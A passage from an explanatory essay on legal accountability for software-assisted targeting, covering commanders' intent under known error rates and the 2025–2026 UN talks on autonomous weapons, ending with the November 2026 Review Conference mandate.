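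A prosecutor might argue that the commander knew statistically that errors would occur. Suppose he authorises 1,000 attacks by software that picks a wrong target 1 per cent of the time. He should expect about ten errors, and if errors are independent, the chance of none is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. He can therefore be practically certain that some attacks will go wrong, but he doesn't know which ones, and he means all of them to hit military objectives. A court that treated this as an intention to attack civilians would have trouble explaining why artillery officers, who know that some shells will go astray, are not guilty too. The error rate is more useful in deciding whether he took feasible precautions. If he could have halved the errors with little military disadvantage and chose not to, he may have broken his duty to take them.

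Naming someone in advance therefore works better for consequences that don't depend on intent, such as military discipline, removal from command, or a manufacturer's contractual duty to pay compensation. It can also affect what the named person knows. If every error report must reach him, he can't plead ignorance for long, and if he carries on regardless, prosecutors could at least argue that he was reckless. A scheme that names a commander but sends the error reports only to the contractor would mostly provide someone to blame, because the commander might not learn of the errors.

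### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states work by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

The expert group's draft elements use "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as their main phrase for the human role. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes how delegates debated its meaning in September 2025. The phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", which most other governments prefer. "Context-appropriate" leaves open how much is required, much as "appropriate levels" does in the US directive. According to Reaching Critical Will, a few participants in early 2026 wanted stronger wording to emphasise that people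 must always retain judgement and control.

The draft that delegates discussed in March 2026 also had a section on responsibility. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed its statement that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The section also referred to a "chain of human command and control", and the coalition replied that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapons themselves.

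The group adopted its final report in September, but governments disagree about what its references to control and human judgement add. A United Nations transcript records Turkey's understanding that they create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law. On that reading, a commander who had complied with Article 57 and the rest of the law of war would not have to do anything more. Turkey also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

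By August, more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a call for negotiations, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by Anews.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva for five days in November 2026, and negotiations ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Russian objections over procedure had forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that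 some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop".

The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

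Even a binding protocol might not cover the nomination cell. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The cell's software can't engage a target, because reviewers approve its targets and a crew fires. If governments keep that definition, lawyers will still have to judge a strike like the one on the market under the existing rules on precautions, war crimes and state responsibility.
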